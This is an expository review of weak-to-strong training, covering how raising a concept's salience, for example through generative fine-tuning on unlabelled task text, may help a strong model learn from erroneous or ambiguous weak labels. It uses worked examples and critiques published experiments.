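# Raising the salience of intended concepts before training on weak labels

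## Weak labels and the salience of a concept

Weak-to-strong training means fine-tuning a capable model on labels from a less capable supervisor. Researchers study it because people may have to train AI systems on work they cannot reliably check, such as very long programs. The labels will then contain mistakes or fit more than one idea of what the trainers want. But a language model pretrained to predict the next word in a huge body of text may already represent the *intended concept*, which is the property the trainers have in mind, such as the truth of a statement or the quality of an answer. In that case, the labels only have to show the model which concept is intended.

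Weak labels can also fit a *competing concept*, which is any property other than the intended one that matches the same labels, such as what the supervisor would say. Several methods try to make the model more likely to learn the intended concept by raising its *salience*, roughly how readily the model uses it, before training on the weak labels. Developers can train the model further on unlabelled text from the task, prompt it, train it on documents that state the concept, or push its internal activations in a chosen direction.

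### Supervisor, student and ceiling

In the standard experiment, from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the human supervisor with a small language model. They fine-tuned this *weak supervisor* on correct labels for a task, then had it label new examples. Its predictions, including the mistakes, are the *weak labels*. They then fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model, the *strong student*, on the weak labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels. That copy's score is the *strong ceiling*, an estimate of how well the student could do with perfect supervision.

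One number summarises the outcome, the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (student score − supervisor score) / (ceiling score − supervisor score)

Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling model 90% and the student 75%. The student has closed 15 points of the 30-point gap between supervisor and ceiling, so its PGR is 0.5. A student that matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that does worse has a negative PGR. Because PGR is measured relative to the ceiling, a method that helps the large model under any labels can improve the student's accuracy without raising its PGR. If the student rises to 80% and the ceiling to 100%, for example, the student's accuracy improves by five points but its PGR is still 0.5.

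On 22 language benchmarks, Burns and colleagues found that students almost always beat their supervisors. The students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than 50%. On the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, which score candidate answers, students usually recovered about 10%. Burns and colleagues left open why the two settings differ so much. One intuition they offer is that weak supervision should suffice when the concept is already salient, or readily available, to the large model.

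### Erroneous and ambiguous labels

Weak labels can be wrong. A supervisor that struggles with arithmetic will mark some false solutions as true. The rule "true solutions get a yes" then fails to fit the data, while the rule "solutions this supervisor would accept get a yes" fits perfectly. Even when every label is correct, the labels may not show which concept is intended. If the training set contains only easy statements that the supervisor always judges correctly, both rules fit equally well.

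Experiments on salience use either ambiguous or erroneous labels, and results from one kind do not necessarily hold for the other. Ambiguous labels carry no evidence against the intended concept, so a method only has to make the model choose that concept over others that fit the labels equally well. With erroneous labels, the method has to make the model learn the intended concept even though some of the labels contradict it.

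D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) draw a similar distinction in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They describe a structural conflict, in which the best-fitting predictor differs from the one the developers want. Their example is a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink helped predict the diagnosis in the training images, so an optimal predictor on those images had to use it, but developers should not expect ink in deployment. Erroneous weak labels create this kind of conflict. Ambiguous ones resemble what D'Amour and colleagues call underspecification, in which many predictors do equally well on data like the training data but differ elsewhere. They compare it to a system with more unknowns than equations. In vision, medical imaging and language tasks, they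 retrained the same model, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, and got predictors that scored alike on ordinary test data but diverged on specially designed tests.

A training loss compares predictions with labels only on the training examples, so two rules that give the same answers on those examples have the same loss, even if they give different answers on other inputs. A large network can represent many such rules. Because they all fit the labels equally well, which one the network learns depends on the starting weights, the step size, the number of steps and what the model retains from pretraining.

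When labels contain errors, more data makes matters worse. Burns and colleagues note that unlimited data would produce perfect imitation of the supervisor and a PGR of zero. Any gain over the supervisor therefore depends on limited data and limited training, and perhaps on imitation being hard. They found that larger students agreed *less* with the supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did. This is less encouraging for human supervision, because their students had no pretraining in how small language models err, whereas a model trained on human writing probably has a very salient representation of what a human would say. With human supervisors, that representation competes with the intended concept.

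### Three measures of salience

The definition of salience as "how readily a model uses a concept it already represents" does not state how to measure readiness. Three measures are in use.

Burns and colleagues propose **linear-probe accuracy** as a possible measure of a concept's salience. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a model's frozen internal activations. If a probe can separate true statements from false ones, then truth lies along some direction in activation space, and later training should find it easily. Burns and colleagues report that, by this measure, fine-tuning on weak labels itself makes the correct concept more salient. *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) likewise measures "concept saliency" by probe performance before and after weak-to-strong training. Earlier work cited in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023)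 gives some support for using probe accuracy to predict what a model will learn. When two features were equally predictive, image models typically came to represent the one that was easier to decode linearly before training.

A probe shows what information can be read out of a model, but the model may use something else. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) starts with an example. BERT, a language model from 2018, encodes who did what to whom in a sentence, and probes recover that information with over 90% accuracy. Yet after fine-tuning on a standard inference dataset, a BERT model treated "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because the two sentences share all their words. Probes can also memorise their training data, as *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More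 Accessible* (2021) points out, so a high score may be partly due to the probe itself.

Lovering and colleagues address the lawyer-and-judge puzzle by measuring how easily a model learns to detect a feature. They train a classifier to detect the feature on successively larger blocks of data and add up its loss on each new block. This total, called the minimum description length, behaves like the area under the loss curve, so it is low for a feature that the model learns from a few examples. They compute the total for a target feature, which always determines the label, and for a spurious feature, which usually accompanies the target. Dividing the spurious feature's total by the target's gives the target's relative extractability, which is above 1 when the target is easier to learn.

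They then tested how much evidence a model needs to learn the target feature rather than the spurious one. They started with training examples that had both features or neither, which left the labels fully ambiguous, and mixed in varying proportions of examples that had only the spurious feature and were labelled negative. In a synthetic test on 200,000 sequences of ten numbers, the spurious feature was the presence of a 2. When the target was equally simple, the presence of a 1, mixing in 0.1% of these negative examples was enough for zero error. When the target was "the first number equals the last", the model kept using the 2 even when a large share of the examples contradicted it.

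The same pattern appeared in pretrained language models judging whether sentences were grammatical. Lovering and colleagues tested 20 pairs of features, such as subject–verb agreement and sentence length, and measured the lowest proportion of counterexamples at which a fine-tuned model became essentially perfect. That proportion fell as relative extractability rose, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5. When the target feature was easier to extract, models used it even if the two features always occurred together in the training data.

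This is the best evidence that salience before training predicts what a model learns, but every label in these experiments was correct, so they cover ambiguity in the labels and not errors. The result is also a correlation. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown extractability to be the cause. They suggest testing this by altering a feature's extractability with an intermediate round of training, then fine-tuning the model and seeing which features it uses. Raising salience before weak-label training amounts to running that test. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) applies the measure to reinforcement learning, using GPT-2 on sentiment and toxicity tasks, with the result stated in its title.

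Another measure is zero-shot accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly when the prompt describes the task but gives no examples. A model that scores well can already use the concept when prompted. Burns and colleagues found that zero-shot accuracy was poor for most model sizes and much better for the largest, which they took as a sign that the knowledge in very large models is fairly easy to elicit. They also warn that pretraining data may have contained many of these tasks in some form, which would make prompting look more effective than it is.

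A low score is harder to interpret, because a model can have a concept that its zero-shot score barely reflects. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on labels the models had generated themselves. They searched for label sets that were logically consistent and in which the model could predict each label from the others. On a test of common misconceptions and a test of arithmetic solutions, this matched training on correct labels, although zero-shot accuracy on the same tasks was often no better than guessing, even with a carefully optimised prompt.

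The measures can give opposite results. To show where their method fails, Wen and colleagues invented a judge who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked a model only which of two poems was better. Their method did no better than chance, and they describe the preference as not salient to the model. It would surely be salient by the other two standards, since whether a text contains the word "sun" must be among the easiest things to decode from a language model, and a few labelled pairs would probably be enough to reveal the preference. The model lacked a link between the word and the question in the prompt. Zero-shot accuracy measures salience *for a given request*, so it can be low even when the concept is easy to decode from the model's representations.

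Burns and colleagues listed "What is a good definition of 'salience'?" as an open problem, and it is still open. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, still infer salience from its supposed effects. They gave a model pairs of arithmetic solutions, one right and one wrong, and added a distracting cue to one at random. For most methods, a note that some character agreed with the solution lowered accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, extra punctuation by less than 5, and a change of tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues hypothesise that the character's agreement is the most salient cue. They may well be right, but salience can't explain the drop in accuracy if the size of that drop is the only evidence of salience. They also tested prompts and probes but no method that fine-tunes the model.

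*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) gives a more precise, theoretical account in a much simpler setting. The intended concept is a single direction in a *d*-dimensional space, and pretraining has identified an *s*-dimensional subspace that contains this direction, but not the direction itself. Awano and Suzuki prove that a two-layer network trained on a weak model's outputs then finds the direction after a number of examples that grows as s^1.5, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of *d*. The network therefore needs fewer weak labels when the subspace is smaller, which gives the few-examples measure an exact counterpart. But the proof assumes that the weak model is already closely aligned with the right direction and that the inputs lie almost entirely in the right subspace. The paper gives no general definition of salience, and its setting includes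 no competing concept that fits the labels better than the intended one.

### An illustration with two features

A calculation with invented numbers covers that missing case. Each training example has a label *y*, an intended feature *z* and a competing feature *e*, each either +1 or −1. The label agrees with *z* on 80% of examples and with *e* on 90%, while *z* and *e* agree on 75%. In a thousand examples, *z* and *e* differ on 250. The label matches *e* on 175 of those and *z* on the other 75, so it fits the wrong feature better.

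The model receives the features at different scales, as *az* and *be*, and predicts the label with a weighted sum of the two. Each feature's scale represents its salience. Training starts from zero weights and reduces the squared error by gradient descent.

For variables of this kind, an agreement rate of 80% means that the product *yz* averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Likewise, *ye* averages 0.8 and *ze* averages 0.5. The first gradient step gives the two features weights proportional to 0.6a and 0.8b. Multiplying each weight by its feature's scale again gives their contributions to the prediction, which are proportional to 0.6a² and 0.8b². The intended feature therefore contributes more once a/b exceeds √(0.8/0.6), or about 1.155, so a scale about 16% larger is enough even though the labels fit the competitor better.

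Now let training run until the error stops falling. Write *u* and *v* for the final weights on the unscaled features *z* and *e*. They satisfy

u + 0.5v = 0.6 and 0.5u + v = 0.8,

so *u* is about 0.27 and *v* about 0.67. The scales have dropped out. Whatever head start *z* had, the model ends up following *e* wherever the two differ. If *z* is the truth, the supervisor's accuracy is 80% and the ceiling 100%. A student that stops after one step with a/b above 1.155 follows *z* everywhere and has a PGR of 1. The fully trained student is right 75% of the time, worse than its supervisor, with a PGR of −0.25.

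With a = 2, b = 1 and a step size of 0.1 (on half the mean squared error), *e* overtakes *z* at the twelfth step. With very small steps, this happens at a training time (steps times step size) of about 1.19. Even an arbitrarily large *a* delays it only to about 1.22, while halving *b* instead delays it to about 4.9. In this example, at least, shrinking the competing feature delays the change far more than enlarging the intended one.

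Salience thus matters most when training is short, provided that the labels contain errors that favour the competitor. If the labels were instead ambiguous, with *y*, *z* and *e* agreeing on every training example, the two contributions would stay in the ratio a² to b² at every step, including at convergence, and the more salient feature would keep its lead.

Burns and colleagues observed a pattern similar to the erroneous case. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. On the language benchmarks, stopping at the best moment would have added about 15 percentage points to PGR compared with training to the end. Finding that moment requires correct labels, so stopping there is useful as a diagnosis but not as a practical method. The rise and fall could also have causes other than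 competition between two concepts.

Real networks also favour salient features more than the example suggests. Hermann and colleagues trained small networks on two features whose scale and reliability they controlled separately. Linear models were nearly unbiased, roughly as the equations above suggest. Adding a single hidden layer of standard nonlinear units made a network rely on the larger-scale feature more than its reliability justified, sometimes in preference to a more reliable one, and deeper networks showed a stronger bias. These networks started from random weights and had no pretraining, so the size of the effect in a fine-tuned language model is unknown. But the result that scale stops mattering by the end of training applies to the linear case, and a concept's salience may affect a deep network for longer than it does in the two-feature example.

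## The case for training first on unlabelled task text

In the two-feature example, a modest increase in the scale of the intended feature was enough to put it ahead early in training. The cheapest proposed way to produce such an increase uses no labels. Developers collect text from the task, such as reviews if the model will judge sentiment or answers if it will judge answer quality, and continue the model's ordinary next-word training on that text. This extra step, called *generative fine-tuning*, comes before they fine-tune the model on the weak labels.

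Tracking the intended concept can help a model predict task text. If a review begins "I returned it after", a model that represents the reviewer's annoyance will predict the remaining words better than one that doesn't, so training on reviews should strengthen whatever internal features track the reviewer's mood. Similarly, an answer with a careless first paragraph will probably have a careless second one, so a model that tracks quality will predict it more easily. This training requires no labels for sentiment or quality. It makes the concept prominent before the model is trained on weak labels, so even noisy labels are enough to pick it out.

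Awano and Suzuki's theory suggests that if further text halved the dimension of the subspace that pretraining has identified, the student would need about 65% fewer weak labels. This is because the number of labels needed scales as s^1.5, where s is that dimension. However, they do not model how extra text would narrow the subspace.

The approach suits a supervisor who can't check answers, because it requires only unlabelled text. Unlike training on documents that state the concept, it also doesn't require anyone to put the concept into words. But length, tone and the writer's identity also help to predict the next word of an answer, so generative fine-tuning should strengthen those competing concepts too. The method works only if it strengthens the intended concept more than the competing ones, and the argument for it doesn't guarantee that it will.

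### From product reviews to task-adaptive pretraining

Training first on unlabelled text predates today's language models. In *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, Dai and Le (2015) trained a recurrent network to read text into its internal state and then reproduce it from that state. They used the resulting weights as the starting point for a classifier. Training the network to predict the next word also worked as a first step. Additional unlabelled text improved the classifier on new examples, which they considered especially useful for tasks with few labels.

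Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, asked whether a model trained only to predict text would learn to represent sentiment. They trained a network to predict the next character in over 82 million Amazon product reviews, which they chose because they resembled the text of the task. The network did learn to represent sentiment, and a single unit, which became known as the sentiment neuron, tracked it.

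Burns and colleagues cite this result as a case in which fine-tuning on reviews makes sentiment salient. That reading is slightly generous, because the network was trained from scratch on reviews alone. The experiment shows that learning to predict text can create a representation of an unlabelled concept, but not that training on more text makes a concept more salient in a general-purpose model that already represents it.

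Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) ran a closer test in *Don't Stop Pretraining*. They started with RoBERTa, a language model that had learned to fill in masked words in 160 gigabytes of varied English text. They continued this training for 100 passes over the texts in a task's own training set, without the labels, and then fine-tuned the model on correct labels. The extra step, which they call task-adaptive pretraining, raised scores on all eight classification tasks, by between 0.5 and 4.4 points. The largest gain, from 63.0 to 67.4, was on classifying why one paper cites another, a task with only 1,688 labelled examples. On three of the four tasks with 18,000 or more labels, the gain was at most 0.6 points.

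The amount of text also mattered. Gururangan and colleagues had 500 labelled sentences from medical abstracts, and further training on those sentences raised the score only from 79.3 to 79.8. Training instead on about 180,000 unlabelled sentences from the same source raised it to 83.4.

*Rethinking Semi-supervised Learning with Language Models* (Shi, Tonolini and colleagues, 2023) studied how the benefit depends on the number of labels. The study used the smaller version of RoBERTa on five tasks: film-review sentiment (two datasets, IMDB and SST-2), product-review ratings, and the topics of news articles and online questions. The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, averaged over five runs.

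| Task | Few labels | Few labels, no extra text | Few labels, text first | All labels, no extra text | All labels, text first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 40 | 74.7 | 82.6 | 93.0 | 93.5 |
| IMDB | 20 | 83.3 | 86.9 | 93.9 | 94.0 |
| Amazon reviews | 250 | 53.1 | 58.4 | 65.0 | 65.6 |
| Yahoo questions | 500 | 65.4 | 68.8 | 75.3 | 75.4 |
| AG News | 40 | 84.6 | 84.0 | 94.8 | 95.0 |

On four of the five tasks, training first on unlabelled text raised scores by 3.4 to 7.9 points when labels were few and by almost nothing when they were plentiful. On the fifth, AG News, scores fell slightly at 40 labels. SST-2 scores varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 6.1 points before the extra step and 4.0 after it, so the exact size of that gain is uncertain. Sometimes little text was needed; on the Yahoo questions, 1,000 unlabelled examples improved F1 by 5.5%.

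The models learned the intended concept from fewer labels after training on the extra text. This is good evidence for the approach if we measure salience by how few examples a model needs to learn a concept. But Shi and colleagues used only correct labels and did not measure whether competing concepts also became easier to learn.

Shi and colleagues' comparison with self-training is more relevant to the problem of erroneous labels. In self-training, a model trained on a few correct labels guesses labels for the remaining examples, and a new model learns from both sets of labels. This resembles weak-to-strong training, except that the model supplying the labels is no weaker than the one learning from them. With 40 correct labels on SST-2, four of the five self-training methods scored below 43, compared with 74.7 for fine-tuning on the 40 labels alone. The researchers suggest that errors in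 the guessed labels built up from round to round. Task-adaptive pretraining avoids this problem because it adds no labels.

The two methods can also be combined. Shi and colleagues cite *Task-adaptive Pre-training and Self-training are Complementary for Natural Language Understanding* (Li, Yavuz and colleagues, 2021) as noting that self-training can improve when it starts from a model already trained on the task's text. This is some evidence that the extra step remains useful when the later labels contain mistakes, though those mistakes did not come from a much weaker supervisor.

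### The reward-model experiment

Burns and colleagues tried generative fine-tuning on the data for ChatGPT's reward models, where weak supervision had worked worst. Each example contains a conversation ending with a user's message, at least two candidate replies, and a person's judgement of which reply is better.

Burns and colleagues first continued a pretrained student's next-word training on every conversation together with each of its replies. They ignored the judgements, so the model trained on the worst-ranked replies in the same way as on the best. Reward models more commonly start from a model fine-tuned on demonstrations of good behaviour. By reusing the comparison data, Burns and colleagues avoided introducing a new supervised dataset.

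Next, they replaced the layer that predicts the next word with one that gives a single score. The student scores both replies to the same conversation, and the difference becomes a probability:

P(reply 2 is better) = σ(score of reply 2 − score of reply 1)

Here σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5.

The weak labels were a small reward model's predicted probabilities. The student trained on them for one pass through the data, without early stopping.

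Without the generative step, students usually recovered about 10% of the performance gap and almost never more than 20%. With it, their accuracy improved and PGR rose by approximately 10–20%, measured against a ceiling model that had received the same extra step. Burns and colleagues do not specify whether this means percentage points or a relative increase, but their other figures suggest percentage points. Stopping training when accuracy on the correct labels peaked added about 5 points on its own, and the two techniques together brought PGR to approximately 30–40%. A relative increase of 20% would have raised PGR only from 10% to 12%, too little to account for the combined result.

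A PGR of 30–40% would make reward modelling competitive with the results on language benchmarks and chess puzzles. But that figure combines generative fine-tuning with early stopping that relies on correct labels, so developers could not obtain it in practice. With generative fine-tuning alone, they could hope for roughly 20–30%.

The way the gains combine also fits the two-feature example. If generative fine-tuning gives answer quality a similar temporary lead, stopping early should preserve more of that lead. This is only a possible explanation, because the published figures are too approximate to show whether early stopping helped more after the generative step than before it.

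In the main experiment, the students received the generative step but their supervisors did not. Burns and colleagues also ran a version in which both received it, and PGR was still higher than when neither did. The improvement therefore does not depend on the student seeing text that its supervisor did not see. Burns and colleagues thought the method could be applied in all their settings and called it promising for future work, but they report results only for reward modelling, on a private dataset and with OpenAI's own models.

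### How the choice of ceiling changes PGR

Generative fine-tuning also improved the models that Burns and colleagues trained on correct labels, so they gave the ceiling model the same extra step.

Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student 61% and the ceiling model 70%, so PGR is 1/10, or 0.10. Generative fine-tuning then raises the student to 64% and the ceiling to 74%. PGR is now 4/10, or 0.40, against the old ceiling, but 4/14, or about 0.29, against the new one. Using the old ceiling makes the gain in PGR look over 50% larger.

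Using the old ceiling can even show a gain when the student has recovered no larger a share of what the model could do. If the ceiling rises to 74% and the student only to 61.4%, PGR stays at 0.10 against the new ceiling but appears to rise to 0.14 against the old one.

PGR also depends on the supervisor's accuracy. Suppose the supervisor also receives the generative step and improves to 62%, and a student trained on its better labels reaches 65%, with the ceiling still at 74%. This student is the most accurate so far, but its PGR is 3/12, or 0.25, lower than the 0.29 above. Comparing experiments therefore requires all three accuracies as well as the ratio.

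The adjusted ceiling is the right choice for measuring how much of a model's potential the weak labels bring out, but it does not remove every effect other than salience. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, unlabelled text added 7.9 points on SST-2 with 40 labels and only 0.5 with the full training set. A step that helps a model learn from poor supervision, but hardly matters with good supervision, will raise PGR even after the adjustment. In the invented example, a student that rises to 64% while the ceiling rises only to 70.5% has a PGR of 0.38. PGR would be the same whether the student improved because the intended concept became more salient or because the student no longer had to learn the format of the task from the weak labels.

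### Whether salience explains the gain

Burns and colleagues present the reward-model experiment as a test of the idea that greater salience improves weak-to-strong training. The result fits that idea, but the generative step changed several things besides salience. Better replies in the text may have carried information about the correct answers. The model also became familiar with chat conversations and received more training. Burns and colleagues report no comparison with unrelated text and no measurement of salience before and after the step.

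They discuss the problem of leakage themselves, which occurs when information about the correct answers enters through a step that should contain none. Ignoring the human judgements removes the obvious source of leakage, and training on the worst replies as well as the best means the model isn't simply learning to imitate good ones. But people or models stronger than the student may have written some of the replies, and those replies would contain information about what better answers look like.

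Suppose each conversation has one reply from a strong writer and one from a weak writer, and people prefer the strong writer's reply 75% of the time. After generative fine-tuning, the student can easily distinguish the two styles. The weak labels are only 65% accurate, but they favour the strong writer slightly more often than not. That may be enough for the student to learn to always choose the strong writer's reply. It would then be 75% accurate, ten points above its supervisor, without using the content of the replies.

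We don't know whether anything like this happened. It would matter most for the future systems that motivate the research, because developers training a model to exceed every available writer would have no text from better ones. Burns and colleagues suggest collecting replies only from weaker models, which would be the most direct control. If the gain remained, it could not have come from superior writers. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the weak models' replies might be so uniformly poor that tracking quality would no longer help to predict them. The method would then fail for lack of suitable text, even if its basic idea were correct. The weak replies would therefore need to vary in quality.

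Adaptation to the domain or format is, I think, harder to rule out than leakage.

The students began as pretrained models with no training as assistants, so chat conversations were relatively unfamiliar text. Without the generative step, a student has to adapt to them while it learns from the weak labels. Training on thousands of conversations first lets it use the labels to learn which replies are better. This would improve the results even if the generative step did not make answer quality more salient.

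Training on the conversations without the replies would help separate the two explanations. It would teach the model the topics and the users' side of the format, but nothing about how good and bad replies differ. If most of the gain remained, the salience of reply quality could hardly be the cause. A stricter version would pair each reply with the wrong conversation. This would keep the vocabulary, style and layout the same, but the model could not learn how well a reply answers its question.

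The older experiments give mixed evidence on this point. Gururangan and colleagues tested training first on unlabelled text from a different task in the same field. On a task about relations between scientific terms, the task's own text raised the score from 77.3 to 79.3, and text from the citation task raised it to 79.1. The similar gains suggest that the model benefited more from familiarity with computer-science writing than from a concept specific to the task. On a task about chemicals and proteins, however, text from another biomedical task lowered the score from 81.9 to 80.4, while the task's own text raised it to 82.6.

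A result from Shi and colleagues suggests that the concept matters more than the format. With 100 labels on SST-2, whose examples are short, training first on the dataset's own text raised the score from 84.0 to 85.4. Training first on the longer film reviews in IMDB instead raised it to 88.5. Familiarity with SST-2's exact format can't explain why text in a different format worked better. The shared concept of sentiment may be responsible, but both datasets also concern films, and the longer reviews contain richer language.

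The remaining possibility is that more training of any kind improves the model. The control for this is to train on the same number of tokens (words and word fragments) of unrelated text. Gururangan and colleagues ran a similar control. They trained RoBERTa for 12,500 steps on a large body of text either from the task's field or from a distant one, such as biomedical papers before a task on product reviews. Unrelated text lowered the score on five of the eight tasks, left it unchanged on one and raised it on two. On the citation task, computer-science papers raised the score from 63.0 to 75.4 and news articles raised it to 66.4, so the news articles gave about a quarter of the gain.

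General improvement therefore probably doesn't explain most of the gains with RoBERTa. But those experiments used correct labels and a model that fills in masked words, and a much larger next-word model trained on weak labels might respond differently.

These controls vary the text, but researchers would also have to measure salience to find out whether it changes, for example with linear probes before and after the generative step. The probes would need correct preference labels, which is acceptable for a diagnosis. They should also cover competing concepts, such as a reply's length, its author and whether the supervisor would choose it. Salience would be a convincing explanation if training on replies from weak models made quality easier to decode relative to these concepts and raised PGR, while training on unrelated text did neither.

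A better probe score would not be enough by itself. Leakage could also make quality easier to decode, since the model might learn to recognise quality from good replies by strong writers. Salience would then be part of the explanation, but the method would still depend on text that a weak supervisor may not have. A model can also encode information that it does not use after fine-tuning, as the example of the lawyer and the judge showed.

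### Replications and related results

Searches of arXiv preprints found no independent replication of the reward-model experiment on open models. A replication may exist elsewhere, but for now the evidence for the gain of 10–20 points comes only from the original experiment.

*Explanation, Debate, Align* probably restates earlier results on generative fine-tuning rather than replicating them. It lists the step among its methods and reports that it raised PGR by approximately 10–20%, and to 30–40% in combination with early stopping. Burns and colleagues had published the same figures the year before. The paper also repeats their result for a different technique, an added loss term that rewards confident predictions, which raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. A replication might produce similar results, but such close agreement on several approximate ranges would be surprising.

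The description of the experiment raises further doubts. According to the paper, its models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in computing power. The researchers reportedly accessed them through OpenAI's public interface and replaced their output layers, but that interface does not give outside users the access to model internals needed to do this. The results also include ChatGPT reward modelling, although the methods section describes language benchmarks and chess puzzles but no reward-modelling data.

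The paper's test of its own components is also inconsistent. It removes one method at a time and reports the performance without it, so a lower score should mean that the missing method was more important. The caption lists generative fine-tuning as one of the two most important methods, but removing it left the highest scores in the table (accuracy 0.85, PGR 0.70), which would make it the least important of the three. The paper reports a p-value of 0.01 for the benefit of generative fine-tuning, but this should not count as independent support, because a significance test can't resolve uncertainty about which models and data produced the numbers.

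Other researchers have reproduced the basic weak-to-strong set-up on open models. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) largely reuses OpenAI's published code, with Qwen-7B as the student and 28 smaller models as supervisors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses newer students, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with supervisors of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. In the procedures both papers describe, the students go straight from pretraining to weak labels, so neither paper tests generative fine-tuning. Their set-ups do make it easier for researchers outside OpenAI to test it.

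The closest recent analogue is *Preference-based Antibody Expression Ranking* (2026), which trains a model of protein sequences to rank antibodies, using a mixture of reliable comparisons and between 1,000 and 4.2 million weak ones. The paper compares this training with and without first continuing the model's pretraining on unlabelled antibody sequences. Performance generally rose with more weak data in both conditions, but the rise was steadier and more sustained with the extra pretraining and fluctuated noticeably without it.

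One would expect this pattern if unlabelled data made weak labels easier to use. But the weak comparisons came from immunisation data rather than from a less capable model with its own systematic errors. Antibody sequences also differ from the large amounts of text that general-purpose language models have already been trained on, so adaptation to the domain may account for more of the benefit than it would in language.

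A replication in language would not need a frontier model. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) trains reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness on saved checkpoints of two open models, 317 from OLMo-7B and 154 from Pythia-6.9B, so the students differ in how much general pretraining they have received. It uses 4,000 examples for the ceiling, another 4,000 for the weak labels and 4,000 for testing. A replication could add a generative training step at a few checkpoints, using replies from known writers, and compare it with the same step on an equal amount of unrelated text. This would test the size of the gain and the most important rival explanations.

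## The case that weak labels themselves raise salience

Generative fine-tuning may be unnecessary, because training on the weak labels can itself make the intended concept more salient. Developers could then use a first round of weak-label training to prepare the model and a second, simpler step to pick out the concept.

Training on weak labels could itself make the truth more salient. Gradient descent strengthens the internal features that agree with the labels, and truth is one of them whenever the supervisor does better than chance. In the two-feature example, the first step of training gave weight to both the intended feature and the competing one. A student might therefore repeat many of its supervisor's mistakes and still represent the truth more clearly than it did before training.

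### Probing a model before and after weak labels

Burns and colleagues tested for this effect on a subset of their language benchmarks. They froze a pretrained model and trained a linear probe on its final activations, just before the layer that predicts the next word. Trained on correct labels, the probe averaged 72% accuracy. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%, so the probe fell ten points short of the accuracy the model could reach.

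They then fine-tuned the model on weak labels, froze it again and trained a new probe on correct labels. This probe was 78% accurate, which closes 60% of the gap between 72% and 82%. It also clearly beat the ordinary student, the same fine-tuned model with the output layer it learned from the weak labels. Training on the weak labels made the correct answers easier to read from the model, even though those labels included the supervisor's mistakes.

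The result has at least two explanations besides greater salience. One is that fine-tuning on almost any labels for the task might carry an existing representation of correctness forward to the final layer. A pretrained model's final activations serve to predict the next word, so a clear linear representation of correctness may exist in an earlier layer and be weaker in the last one. Carrying it forward would improve the probe even if the model as a whole represented the concept no more clearly than before. Probing every layer before and after fine-tuning would test this.

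The other explanation is that the model learned to represent the supervisor's opinion. That opinion is informative, so a probe trained on correct labels can combine it with what the model already represented. In an invented test of 1,000 questions, the supervisor answers 700 correctly. The table shows how many a probe might get right.

| | Supervisor right (700) | Supervisor wrong (300) | All (1,000) |
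|---|---|---|---|
| Before weak labels | 540 | 180 | 720 |
| After weak labels | 665 | 115 | 780 |

Overall accuracy rises from 72% to 78%, as in the real experiment. But on the questions the supervisor gets wrong, accuracy falls from 60% to 38%. Truth has become harder to read in the cases where developers need the student to disagree with its supervisor. The published averages are consistent with both this case and a real gain in salience. Separate probe scores for the questions the supervisor gets wrong would show which one occurred.

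### Linearising a concept, then probing for it

Burns and colleagues suggest a two-stage method based on their result. Developers would first "linearize" the intended concept, for example by ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels, and then find it with a linear-probe method. The second stage would be an easier problem because a linear probe has far fewer possible solutions than a whole network.

However, the probe that reached 78% was trained on correct labels, which developers would not have for tasks they can't check. A new probe trained on the weak labels would probably reproduce the fine-tuned student, whose output layer is already a linear classifier on the same activations and learned from the same labels. The student was less accurate than 78%.

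The second stage therefore needs information that the weak labels don't contain. It could come from a few expensive, carefully checked labels, or from requiring the answers to be logically consistent. Burns and colleagues also found in preliminary tests that rewarding confident predictions helped linear probes. None of this shows how close to the 78% a probe could get without correct labels.

Research on misleading cues in image classification offers a partial precedent. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) studies Waterbirds, a dataset of bird pictures pasted onto photographs of land or water. The task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds. In about 95% of the training images the background matches the bird, so a classifier can do well by using the background.

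They fine-tuned an image model on this data, and its accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background was 73.8%. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same model reached 93.7%. In a version of the data where bird and background always matched, the two figures were 38.4% and 94%. The models could recognise the birds but gave the backgrounds too much weight.

To fix this, they retrain only the network's last layer on a small, separate set of images in which backgrounds don't predict the type of bird. This matched or beat much more complicated methods on standard tests of misleading cues.

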